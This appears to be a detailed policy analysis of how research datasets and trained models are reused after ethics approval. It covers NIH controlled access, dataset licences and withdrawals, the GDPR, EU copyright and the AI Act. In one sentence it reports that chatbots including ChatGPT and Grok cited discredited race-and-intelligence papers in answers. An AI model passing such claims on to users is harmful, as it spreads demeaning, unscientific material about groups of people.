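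NIH suspended Pesta's access for three years in 2021, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed, and his university fired him the following year. By then he already had both datasets. The group has produced at least 16 papers from them, which mainstream geneticists reject as biased and unscientific. Pesta denies misleading NIH and defends the research. He told his university that he had destroyed the data but could not be sure Fuerst had no copy.

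The papers have also spread further than the data, and data access committees cannot withdraw published claims. Posts based on the papers have had millions of views on social media, and chatbots including ChatGPT and Grok have cited some of the papers in answers about race and intelligence.

The first approval is hard to classify. Pesta's group used the data differently from what NIH had approved, which resembles a case where later changes make a risk tier outdated, but the group had planned the change before applying. The second approval was wrong from the start, because NIH's own files already contained the evidence against it.

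In the *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, the scientists who run the ABCD Study stressed that nobody had released names or other identifying details. That matters for privacy, but these papers can demean people without naming them, including people who were never in the data. The scientists learned of the papers from a researcher who had seen posts about them online. They chose not to tell the families, fearing this would cause distress and draw more attention to the claims. Some parents told the Times that they would never have taken part if they had known.

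### Licences

A licence takes less effort than the other controls. The maker of a dataset writes the terms once and lets anyone download the files, which suits open science, but the maker may never learn who has them.

In *An Ethical Highlighter*, the Cornell team reported that 69% of the images in MegaFace, another large collection of face photographs, carried Creative Commons licences barring commercial use. Papers that cite MegaFace show that companies obtained it anyway. Those companies may not all have broken a licence, since a company can also do non-commercial research, but the photographers had no practical way to find out.

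Models trained on restricted datasets make the problem worse. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and banned redistribution of the data. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on the dataset. Only three repeated the non-commercial condition, and the other 18 used licences that allow commercial use. A company that trained its own model on the photographs would clearly break the terms, but the dataset's licence does not clearly forbid it from downloading much the same product from one of the other 18 repositories.

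Many developers seem to think that a dataset's licence does not cover models trained on it. Peng's team found 14 online discussions in which people asked about this, several of them concerning ImageNet, a large image collection licensed only for non-commercial research and education. A representative of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, replied that model weights "may be considered derivative enough to be ok for commercial use" and added that this was subjective. Peng's team rightly calls its evidence on commercial use tentative and anecdotal, since a few forum posts cannot show how common the practice is.

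Better-drafted licenses would close some of these gaps. The Montreal Data License, for example, lets a dataset's maker set separate terms for models trained on it. Makers could also prohibit the specific uses that worry them, because a ban on "commercial" use leaves a police force free to use the data. But someone still has to detect a breach, and it is hard to prove which data a finished model was trained on.

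Written advice has even less force. The sample questionnaire for LFW in *Datasheets for Datasets* warns against using the dataset for high-stakes tasks, but also mentions that it could be used for face identification, which can be a high-stakes task when police do it.

Licences may still deter people who read them. Those people leave no trace, so the surveys of breaches above would not include them.

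### Withdrawing a dataset

Withdrawing a dataset can limit harm by making it hard to get, or by making clear that researchers should no longer use it. The 2019 withdrawals did neither well, because copies were already in circulation and neither team said clearly on its dataset's page that people should stop using it. The Duke address stopped working. When the MS-Celeb-1M site came down, its licence went too, so anyone who found a copy later had no official text telling them that sharing it was forbidden.

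A better withdrawal would state the reason, name the known derivatives and ask conferences to refuse papers that use them. Reviewers would then have to work out which data a paper had used, which is difficult. None of the 38 datasets that Peng's team checked for a permanent identifier had one, and the team could not tell which dataset 42 of 446 citations referred to.

Some data cannot be effectively withdrawn once published. The preprint server arXiv publishes the finished text of most papers along with their source files, which can include comments that authors forgot to delete. Authors grant arXiv an irrevocable licence and can do little to remove a file afterwards. Researchers have scanned these files and found passwords and private keys. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, argue that studies of such data should therefore avoid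 drawing extra attention to what they find. This makes the person reusing the data solely responsible for protecting those exposed, but there may be no one else who can do so.

Withdrawing a dataset also makes it harder for outsiders to find out what is wrong with products already trained on it. For this reason, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who exposed offensive labels in ImageNet, have warned about datasets disappearing. Keeping a restricted copy for auditors would help, although someone would have to pay for it and decide who counts as an auditor.

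Peng's team would rather have makers maintain a dataset for as long as people use it, updating the terms and approving unusual derivatives. Dataset makers told them that this work already earns little credit and that a lasting duty would put people off. A graduate student who releases a dataset and then changes jobs is unlikely to still be checking requests ten years later.

### Agreements and controlled access

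Under controlled access, a committee reviews each request before anyone gets the data, and the user signs a data use agreement that limits what they may do. NIH applies this to 21 of the 28 human genomic repositories it runs or supports. Users promise to do only the approved research, not to re-identify anyone, and to report a breach within 24 hours. They must reapply every year, which is a kind of reclassification trigger that the face datasets lacked.

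*Human Genomic Data* (2025), a review of how well the system works by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 40 violations that NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024. Seven involved research outside the approved request and three broke limits on later use, so at least a quarter were cases of downstream reuse. Another ten were only failures to cite the database. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases, and often imposed none if researchers reported the problem themselves and fixed it quickly.

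McIntire counted at least 63 incidents since 2007 in government records, including data left vulnerable to theft. NIH says it approved more than 92,000 requests over the same period. That is about 7 incidents for every 10,000 approvals, but neither number is reliable. GAO found that NIH learned of violations from renewal forms, researchers who reported themselves and whistleblowers, and did not proactively audit whether users followed its security rules, so the 63 include only incidents that somebody noticed. The 92,000 is also odd because GAO reports about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023 alone, so the two agencies are probably counting different things.

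Unlike a licence, controlled access still let NIH know who had its data, order Pesta to stop, and shut him out of its other repositories. Committees can also refuse access. McIntire reports that British authorities blocked one of Pesta's co-authors and his European colleagues from the country's genetic repository because they were not "bona fide researchers". But a refusal works only if nobody else passes the data on, and Pesta's collaborators were not eligible for the American data either.

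In practice, the committee mostly has to trust the applicant. Bioethics Today's *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust* describes a system in which researchers explain their goals and promise to avoid stigmatising work. In 2024, according to McIntire's sources, a researcher in China obtained ABCD data by faking a post at an American university. Staff can check an affiliation, but a false purpose is much harder to spot because a proposal on sex differences in the brain is ordinary.

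Stricter access controls keep the data on the owner's computers. NIH's All of Us programme, which aims to enrol at least a million people, makes researchers work inside a cloud platform. Staff carry out random audits, and the system alerts them when someone moves a large amount of data. On such a platform, Pesta could not easily have analysed the files on a home computer or sent them to a foreign laboratory, as he did with the Philadelphia data. He could still have submitted a misleading proposal and published the results. *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), also found that NIH had not ensured that authorised users' access stayed within the programme's own policies.

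These controls burden researchers and their institutions. Since January 2025, users of NIH's controlled genomic data have had to attest that their institution's computers meet a federal security standard that COGR, an association of research universities, calls much stricter than the earlier guidance. The requirement now covers the ABCD data too. NIH plans to let researchers at institutions without such systems work inside its own platform, but the launch has been delayed from spring to autumn 2026, according to the ABCD Study's *Data Sharing* page. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) has warned that rigid standards burden institutions with fewer resources.

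The amount of research this delays is unknown. According to ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, researchers have published more than 1,800 peer-reviewed articles using ABCD data. Many of those articles would presumably not exist if only the original team could have used the data. Researchers at small universities are the most likely to give up, and they are no more likely than others to misuse data.

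NIH (2025) has proposed extending controlled access to more of the research it funds. Its December 2025 draft policy lists types of data that would need controlled access, including genomic data, personal health data and images of the face or head. For other types, institutions would consider, among other things, whether the data could cause "group harm". Data that researchers have already shared would need a risk assessment but no new controls, which is realistic because copies are hard to call back. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the draft as under consideration in November 2026.

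What counts as harm to a group can also change with the government. Early in 2025 NIH revised its access guidelines for one large genetic database, and the description of stigmatising research no longer mentioned skin colour, ancestry or ethnicity. A committee that reads the new wording narrowly could approve a study like Pesta's without being deceived, because the guidelines would no longer count the harm.

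### NIH's rule on generative models

The face datasets had exposed a gap, since their terms covered the data but perhaps not a model trained on it. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) directly addresses this gap for generative models, which produce new material resembling their training data. If an approved user trains one on controlled-access genomic data, NIH treats the model, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data.

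If a university team wants to train a model to generate realistic genetic sequences, NIH must first approve that use of the data. The team may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, so it cannot post the weights online with its paper. When the project closes, the team must delete both the model and the data unless it renews its approval. No one on the team may paste the data into a public chatbot.

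NIH worries that a model may memorise records and reveal them to its users. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published two months later, called the restrictions a temporary pause and promised guidance. It also asked the public how large the leakage risk was and which techniques would reduce it. NIH thus imposed the rule before it had a good estimate of the risk, which is defensible because it can lift a pause later but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

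The rule covers only generative models, so its wording seems to exclude a model that just scores people for disease risk, though the general ban on sharing derivatives might still apply. It also addresses leaks and leaves misuse to the ordinary approval process. The race science papers contained statistics and no generative model, so the rule would not have applied to them.

Enforcement has the same weakness as the rest of the system. A model's weights fit on an ordinary drive, and NIH would probably learn of a forgotten or hidden copy only if someone reported it. The rules also make work harder for honest researchers. Outsiders cannot test a published model without first getting approval for the data, and once the team has deleted the model, anyone who doubts a result has to train it again. AMIA has asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments, which would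 make results easier to check if the platforms have enough computing power.

### How many low-rated datasets did no harm?

These datasets all came to notice because something had gone wrong or because they were unusually popular, so they do not show what happens to an ordinary dataset. The Cornell team picked 14 datasets that researchers had used widely or critics had attacked in public, and 11 of them had been taken down by 2020. Review boards may have exempted thousands of others, or approved them as minimal risk as the research rules define it, that other people then reused for years without hurting anyone. The number cannot be estimated from these cases.

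Published papers would not supply the number either. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a review of 727 studies that used Reddit posts. Only 13.9% mentioned any ethics review, mostly to record an exemption. A list of low-rated datasets compiled from the literature would therefore miss most of them.

The known cases may also understate the harm. Tilousi found out how the Havasupai samples had been reused nine years after the team took the last of them, and only because she happened to attend a doctoral presentation that drew on them. Other groups may never have found out. The number of known scandals, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence of how often low risk ratings are right.

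A fair test would follow a random sample of datasets for perhaps ten years from approval, recording who used each one and for what. Peng and colleagues recommend something similar, with regular retrospective studies that do not wait for a backlash. Researchers would also need to find the derivatives of each dataset, which nobody can yet do reliably.

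## Data protection law: purpose limits, anonymised data and trained models

Licences and access agreements bind only the people who accept them, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, applies to personal data whoever holds it. Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. The controller has to reconsider the data for each new purpose, rather than giving a dataset one risk tier and keeping it.

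### Five factors for a new purpose

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a controller may collect personal data only for specified purposes, and may not then use it for an incompatible one. Training a model is usually a new purpose. In *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, Funta and Kohlenz observe that companies rarely collect sales records or loyalty card data to train models, but often try to use them for training later.

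Suppose a hospital scans the chests of 50,000 patients to diagnose and treat them. Years later, a software company offers to buy copies of the scans to train a model it will sell. Handing over the scans is a new use, so the hospital must decide whether that use is compatible with patient care. It can skip this step if the patients consent or if a law specifically allows the reuse. Otherwise the hospital must weigh the five factors in Article 6(4). The table applies them to two products the company could build from the same scans.

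| Factor | A tool that helps radiologists spot lung disease | A score that health insurers use to set prices |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Fairly close, since both serve diagnosis | Weak |
| Context in which the hospital collected the data | Patients might expect hospitals to improve diagnosis, though perhaps not through a sale | Patients shared their scans with people they trusted to treat them |
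| Nature of the data | Health data, which get extra protection | The same |
| Possible consequences for the patients | Few, if the company keeps the scans secure | Higher premiums for patients who later apply for insurance |
| Safeguards | Codes in place of names, limits on copying | The same, but they do not limit what insurers do with the score |

Article 6(4) does not say how to weigh its factors. The insurance score would almost certainly fail the compatibility test, but two hospitals could disagree in good faith about the radiology tool. The fourth factor covers only consequences for the people whose data is used. Most of those who would pay more because of the score never had a scan at this hospital, so the test largely leaves out the harm to them.

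Even if the new purpose passes the test, the GDPR bans the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent or a national law on medical research. A company's business interest is not an exception. The hospital must also tell patients about the new purpose before using their data for it.

The hospital applies the test itself, and usually nobody outside checks the answer. It must be able to justify its decision if a regulator finds out about the sale and investigates. The fine for breaching purpose limitation can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

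### Research and the impact assessment

A university team would find it easier to use the same scans. Article 5(1)(b) treats further use for scientific research as not incompatible with the original purpose, provided the researchers adopt the safeguards in Article 89. They should use no more data than they need, replace names with codes where they can, and work with anonymous data if that is enough for the study. They still need one of the exceptions for health data.

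This privilege covers only research use of the scans. If the university later wants to use them to build commercial software, it has to start again with the five factors. The scope of the privilege therefore depends on what counts as research. According to Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, no EU law currently defines the term in its operative provisions.

Both the university and the company would also have to write a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 requires one before any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk, and it gives large-scale use of health data as an example. The controller describes the planned use, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks to people and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead. It must also review the assessment at least when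 the risk changes.

That last duty is a reclassification trigger, which US research rules mostly lack for exempt studies. It is weak because the controller decides whether the risk has changed, and because the duty ends when the controller no longer holds personal data.

### Anonymised data and the SRB ruling

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. A hospital that truly anonymises its scans can give them to anyone for any purpose, and nobody downstream has to consider whether the reuse is compatible with the original purpose of care. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given factors such as cost, time and available technology.

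Most shared medical data are only pseudonymised, meaning that the hospital replaces each name with a code and keeps the key that links the codes to patients. The coded records remain personal data for the hospital, but it was long unclear whether they were also personal data for a recipient without the key.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this in September 2025, in a case that followed the 2017 collapse of Banco Popular Español. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors were owed compensation, and it invited them to comment. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB replaced the commenters' names with random codes that only it could link back to them. It then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.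 The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte was a recipient. According to the CJEU's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope* (2025), a lower court annulled the finding in 2023, and the CJEU set that judgment aside.

The court held that a comment relates to its author because it expresses a personal opinion. It also held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. This depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. Legal scholars, including Chiara (2025) in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, call this a relative approach to personal data.

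The court applied a different test to the duty to inform people. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), that duty depends on whether the data are personal from the controller's viewpoint at the time of collection.

In the hospital example, the company might receive coded scans that it has no reasonable way of tracing to patients. Its use of them could then fall outside the GDPR, but the hospital must still tell patients who is getting their scans and have lawful grounds for the transfer. Similarly, under the US rule, records without names can fall outside the research regulations while the hospital keeps the key that links them to patients, but in Europe the hospital's duties continue.

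Under the relative approach, a dataset's legal status can also change when it passes to a new holder. If the company sells the coded scans to a health insurer that holds medical files on many of the same patients, the insurer may be able to identify them. The scans would then be personal data again, and the insurer would need legal grounds for using them. But nobody is obliged to check whether the status has changed, and a company that believes the GDPR does not apply has little reason to keep checking.

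### When a trained model counts as anonymous

Suppose instead that the hospital keeps its scans and sells only a model it trained on them. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether models trained on personal data are themselves personal data. The board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that the answer depends on the model.

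Some models clearly contain personal data, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. In other cases, the board said, personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal them. The board said a regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract their data directly from the model or that a user could obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. It did not give a number for "insignificant".

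Developers can support a claim of anonymity by removing personal data before training or by using differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. They can also attack their own model. In membership inference, a standard test, a tester tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The board warned that passing such tests shows resistance only to the attacks a developer has tried. A developer that cannot document its claim may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

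The board also expects regulators to test a model that anyone can download more strictly than one that only employees can use, since nobody knows who will attack a public model or how. A model could therefore count as anonymous while it stays inside the hospital and stop counting as anonymous once someone publishes its weights, even though the hospital's assessment was correct when it was made. The board tells regulators to consider unintended reuse and disclosure, which should catch some of these cases early.

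For cases where the hospital had no right to train on the scans, the board distinguished three situations. If the model still contains personal data and the hospital uses it, regulators must decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If another company uses such a model, that company should have checked appropriately how the developer obtained the data, and more thoroughly when the risks are higher. If the hospital makes the model anonymous before using it, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the original breach should not affect its later use.

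In the third situation, a regulator could still punish the hospital for the unlawful training, but the unlawfulness would not carry over to an insurer that bought the anonymous model. The GDPR would apply again when the insurer fed an applicant's scan into the model, because that scan is personal data. The insurer would need legal grounds for using the scan, and rules on automated decisions might apply. The insurer would not have to consider at any step whether building the model from patients' scans was compatible with the original purpose of care.

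The opinion doesn't analyse the compatibility test or impact assessments, though the board said regulators should apply both where relevant. It does say how specific a developer's purpose should be. Regulators should expect the developer to give the type of model, what it should be able to do, and any context the developer already knows, which could include whether it will sell the model and whether the model is mainly for research or commercial use.

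### Purpose limitation for models

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), by the German philosopher Mühlhoff and the German legal scholar Ruschemeier, argues for closing a gap in data protection law. In its example, patients agree to share medical data for clinical research. Once someone has anonymised the data or trained a model on them, a company could freely reuse the result to score insurance risks or screen job applicants.

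Their argument has three main premises. First, purpose limitation does not automatically cover models, because a model's parameters are not generally personal data. Second, whoever has a powerful model gains power over other people, including people whose data was not used to train it. They warn in a conference abstract published by NomadIT that a reused model could discriminate against a vulnerable group. Third, the law on risk prevention lets a state act before harm occurs if the action is proportionate. Mühlhoff's *New preprint* page describes the goal as democratic control over where and how people may use AI capabilities.

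The German version, *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024), by Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, explains how the rule would work. A developer would have to state a model's purposes in advance, and they would have to be compatible with the purposes for which the training data was collected. These limits would apply for the model's whole life. The hospital could train a model to detect lung disease and share it with other hospitals, but no one could use it to price insurance, even if the model was anonymous.

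The University of Oxford's *Updating Purpose Limitation* page describes the researchers' plans to explore enforcement through the AI Act's database and a tiered system for registering and monitoring models and, where necessary, restricting their purposes.

It is unclear whether this would work. In an abstract reposted by The Living Library, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves write that purpose limitation is "often impossible to enforce" against powerful AI models. They take this as a reason to regulate model training as well as data processing. But a model is a file that people can copy, and an applicant who gets a high price cannot tell which model produced it. A register would mostly restrain companies that fill it in honestly. It might still work fairly well for insurers and large employers, because regulators can demand their records, but much less well for small firms or people who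 download a model privately.

The proposal is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which developers train on text from millions of web pages. People wrote that text for so many different reasons that no stated purpose could be compatible with all of them. If regulators applied the rule strictly, they would come close to banning such models. If they accepted a purpose like "helping users with text", the rule would restrict almost nothing. The proposal makes much more sense for a narrow model trained on data with one clear purpose, like the hospital's scans.

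Part of the gap may also have closed already. On the project's web page, also called *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff argues that secondary use plays no role in how the AI Act assesses a system's risk. That goes too far, because recruitment and health insurance pricing are both on the Act's high-risk list, and a new purpose that makes a system high-risk brings new duties. An insurer that fulfils those duties may still use the model, whatever its origin. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would forbid this use because patients had shared the scans for a different reason.

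The disagreement is about whether the origin of the data should restrict an otherwise legal use. One argument that it should is fairness, since patients might share less if they expected insurers to benefit. But some harmless reuse would then also need permission. If doctors discovered that the lung model could also predict heart failure, they would have to show that this purpose was compatible before sharing the model, even though it might reveal nothing about any patient.

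### The Commission's plan to amend the GDPR

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to extend purpose limitation, but the European Commission has proposed relaxing it for research. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The GDPR changes are not yet in force.

Three parts of the plan matter most for reuse, and the first concerns research. According to the law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, the proposal would automatically treat further processing for research as compatible with the original purpose. Early in the year, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, drafted a compromise text that also treats such reuse as compatible without the Article 6(4) test. The GDPR already comes close to this, so the change alone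 would mainly remove doubt.

The second part defines scientific research in law, which makes the first part much more important. The Commission's definition includes technological development and demonstration, and allows research to serve a commercial interest. It requires the work to aim at increasing society's knowledge and wellbeing and to meet the ethical standards of its field. The company that wanted the hospital's scans for a radiology tool could plausibly call its project research and avoid the five factors, though it would still need an exception for health data.

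The third part would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. This resembles the SRB ruling, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

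The member states rejected that third change in the position that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. They kept the current definition and added rules on pseudonymisation. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl reports that their text would let companies train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymising it, if the companies have a legitimate interest and people can object. The EDPB had already accepted in 2024 that a legitimate interest might justify such training, so this is less of a change than it sounds.

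The European Parliament is further from agreement. Its two lead negotiators on the file began with a joint draft in June 2026 that kept most of the Commission's definition of research, but they have since tabled opposing versions. According to Wyber, Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, would follow the OECD's definition of research and development, while Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would limit the term to autonomous work in the public interest. Some other members would write AI training into the definition, and others would explicitly exclude it. The privacy group noyb says in its *Ranking* that it analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the EU's rules on online tracking.

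Parliament had planned to settle its position in February 2027, but on 7 December 2026 the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks had paused because of divisions inside the largest political group, the European People's Party. Parliament can begin negotiations with the Council only once it has a position.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that large-scale commercial AI development could use rules meant for public-interest science. Wyber, writing for researchers and libraries, worries more about having no definition of scientific research, since regulators and courts would then continue to decide case by case. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, from an association of research funders, calls for a definition based on a project's methods rather than its expected contribution to innovation.

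A definition based on methods would not resolve EDRi's objection, because a good company laboratory also works systematically. The EU's data protection authorities proposed stricter conditions. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that they want research to follow a systematic method, produce verifiable results and be independent. A company training a model for its own product would find independence the hardest condition to meet.

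### LAION and the research exception in copyright

German courts have examined a similar problem in copyright law, in a case against LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg. A 2019 EU directive allows research organisations to copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, and copyright owners cannot opt out. A broader exception lets anyone do this, including companies, unless the owner has reserved the right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable.

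LAION published a dataset of almost six billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a commercially successful image generator, on part of it. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock photo site to check that the image matched its caption.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024. The judges reasoned that compiling a dataset counts as research if it is a step towards gaining knowledge later. They found that LAION's purpose was non-commercial because it gave the dataset away, even though companies also used it. The exception does not cover a research body if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results, but Kneschke had not shown that this was true of LAION.

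An appeal court in Hamburg upheld the outcome in December 2025. It found that the broader exception also covered LAION's copy, because the stock site's written ban on automated downloading was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The case concerned LAION's own copying, and the judges did not decide whether companies may train on the pictures. Because LAION distributes links, a company has to download the images itself and needs its own legal grounds for doing so. It can usually rely only on the broader exception, so it must respect owners who have opted out. To that extent, copyright works like the compatibility test, since each new user has to justify its own copying. But companies can benefit from LAION's work of finding billions of pictures and matching them with captions without passing any such test.

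If LAION had released a trained model, its users might not have needed to copy any photographs, and the dispute would have been about whether the model itself contained copies. A Munich court ruled on that question in November 2025, finding that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies. Its reasoning resembles the EDPB's view that personal data can remain in a model's parameters.

The debate about the GDPR could also affect copyright. Wyber notes that copyright law repeatedly refers to research without defining it, and that the Commission is consulting on a common research exception that will need a definition. Lawmakers could borrow the GDPR's. A definition broad enough to let a company reuse hospital scans as research might then also let it copy photographs whose owners have opted out.

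## EU AI Act tiers: intended purpose and what happens when it changes

The GDPR stops applying once data or a model is truly anonymous, but the AI Act can apply without personal data. It sorts AI systems by their intended purpose, so the insurer that bought the hospital's anonymous lung model would still have duties under it. But the provider decides that purpose, usually before anyone has used the system.

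### From banned uses to unregulated ones

Before a company sells an AI system in the EU, it has to work out which rules apply. The example here is again the customer service chatbot that writes notes on callers.

The company would first check the banned uses, none of which apply to the chatbot. The European Commission's overview of the Act lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The newest, which lawmakers added in 2026, covers systems that make sexual deepfakes.

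The next tier is high-risk, which a system can enter by two routes. The first is through Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. AI in surgical robots is an example. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed this route. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance is now not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

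The other route to the high tier is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The list includes sorting job applications and scoring people's credit but not answering customers' questions, so the chatbot stays out of the high tier as long as its provider describes that as its purpose.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, and make sure people can oversee it. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out this check itself.

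A listed use does not always put a system in the high tier. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk because the system does one of four limited things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves work that a person has already finished.
- It spots departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing human judgement.
- It prepares for an assessment that matters to a listed use.

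Software that files job applications by vacancy would probably qualify for the exemption from the high-risk tier. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate their performance at work, finances or similar traits.

A provider that relies on this filter must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council shortened the database entry in 2026, so it no longer has to summarise why the provider considers the system safe. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission has drafted examples of systems that are high-risk, those that are not, and those the filter exempts.

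Duties to inform people can apply to systems below the high tier as well as to high-risk systems. The chatbot's provider must make sure callers know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. According to Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026), these duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

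Everything else is in the lowest tier, which has no duties of its own. Providers and deployers in every tier must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since 2026 the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### The provider's description decides the tier

The tier depends on the intended purpose as the provider states it, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition a use outside that purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stress this distinction. If a provider sells the chatbot only for customer service, even a predictable chance that a bank will use its notes to judge borrowers does not raise the tier.

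Providers of high-risk systems have to consider foreseeable misuse when they manage risks, but the possibility of misuse cannot make a system high-risk. The classification therefore leaves out harm from misuse by rule, much as the long-range effects clause leaves out some harms in research ethics. Unlike that clause, the AI Act tries to address the harm later, by making whoever changes the system's purpose responsible.

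Foreseeable uses matter more when the provider's description is vague. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses too, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material promotes it.

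Suppose two companies sell the same general-purpose office assistant. One advertises it "for every department, from sales to HR" but bans its use for recruitment in its terms of service. The other leaves recruitment out of its marketing, examples and customer contracts, and clearly tells buyers not to use the assistant for it. Under the draft, the first assistant is high-risk and the second is not, although customers of either company could use it to rank job applicants.

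This prevents a provider from selling its product for recruitment while disclaiming recruitment in the small print. It also makes the tier depend on the provider's paperwork, and careful paperwork costs much less than meeting the high-risk duties. By excluding recruitment, the provider mainly loses revenue from recruitment customers, and it loses little if they buy the assistant anyway.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by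 early December.

### When someone else changes the system

Article 25 of the Act covers what happens after a system is on the market. Under the European Commission's current text, a distributor, deployer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they do one of three things:

- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- They make a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
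- They change the intended purpose of a system outside the high tier, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Under the Act, a change of purpose is the main trigger for reclassifying a reused system, even without any technical change. The party that chose the new use becomes responsible for it.

The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but Article 25 requires it to cooperate closely with the new provider, because the new provider may know little about how the system works. The 2026 amendment specified that this cooperation includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. It also made breaches subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

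The original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. (Read literally, the exception also cancels the sentence that releases the original provider from its role, but lawmakers probably meant it to cancel only the duty to help.) A provider that consistently rules out high-risk uses therefore keeps its system out of the high tier and does not have to help a customer who converts the system anyway.

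Without the documentation, that customer would struggle to complete a conformity assessment. It might drop the plan, which is presumably what lawmakers wanted, or go ahead without telling anyone. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by information systems professor Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that the customer has no clear duty to tell the original provider about the change. It is also unclear whether providers must watch for such changes. A provider may be unable to if thousands of customers connect to its system through their own software.

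The paper also asks what form a ban on high-risk use must take, and whether the provider needs technical safeguards to back it up. Another part of Article 25 requires companies that supply a model, tool or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on what information and help they will give. That duty has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use, so a company could be free of one duty to help and still have the other.

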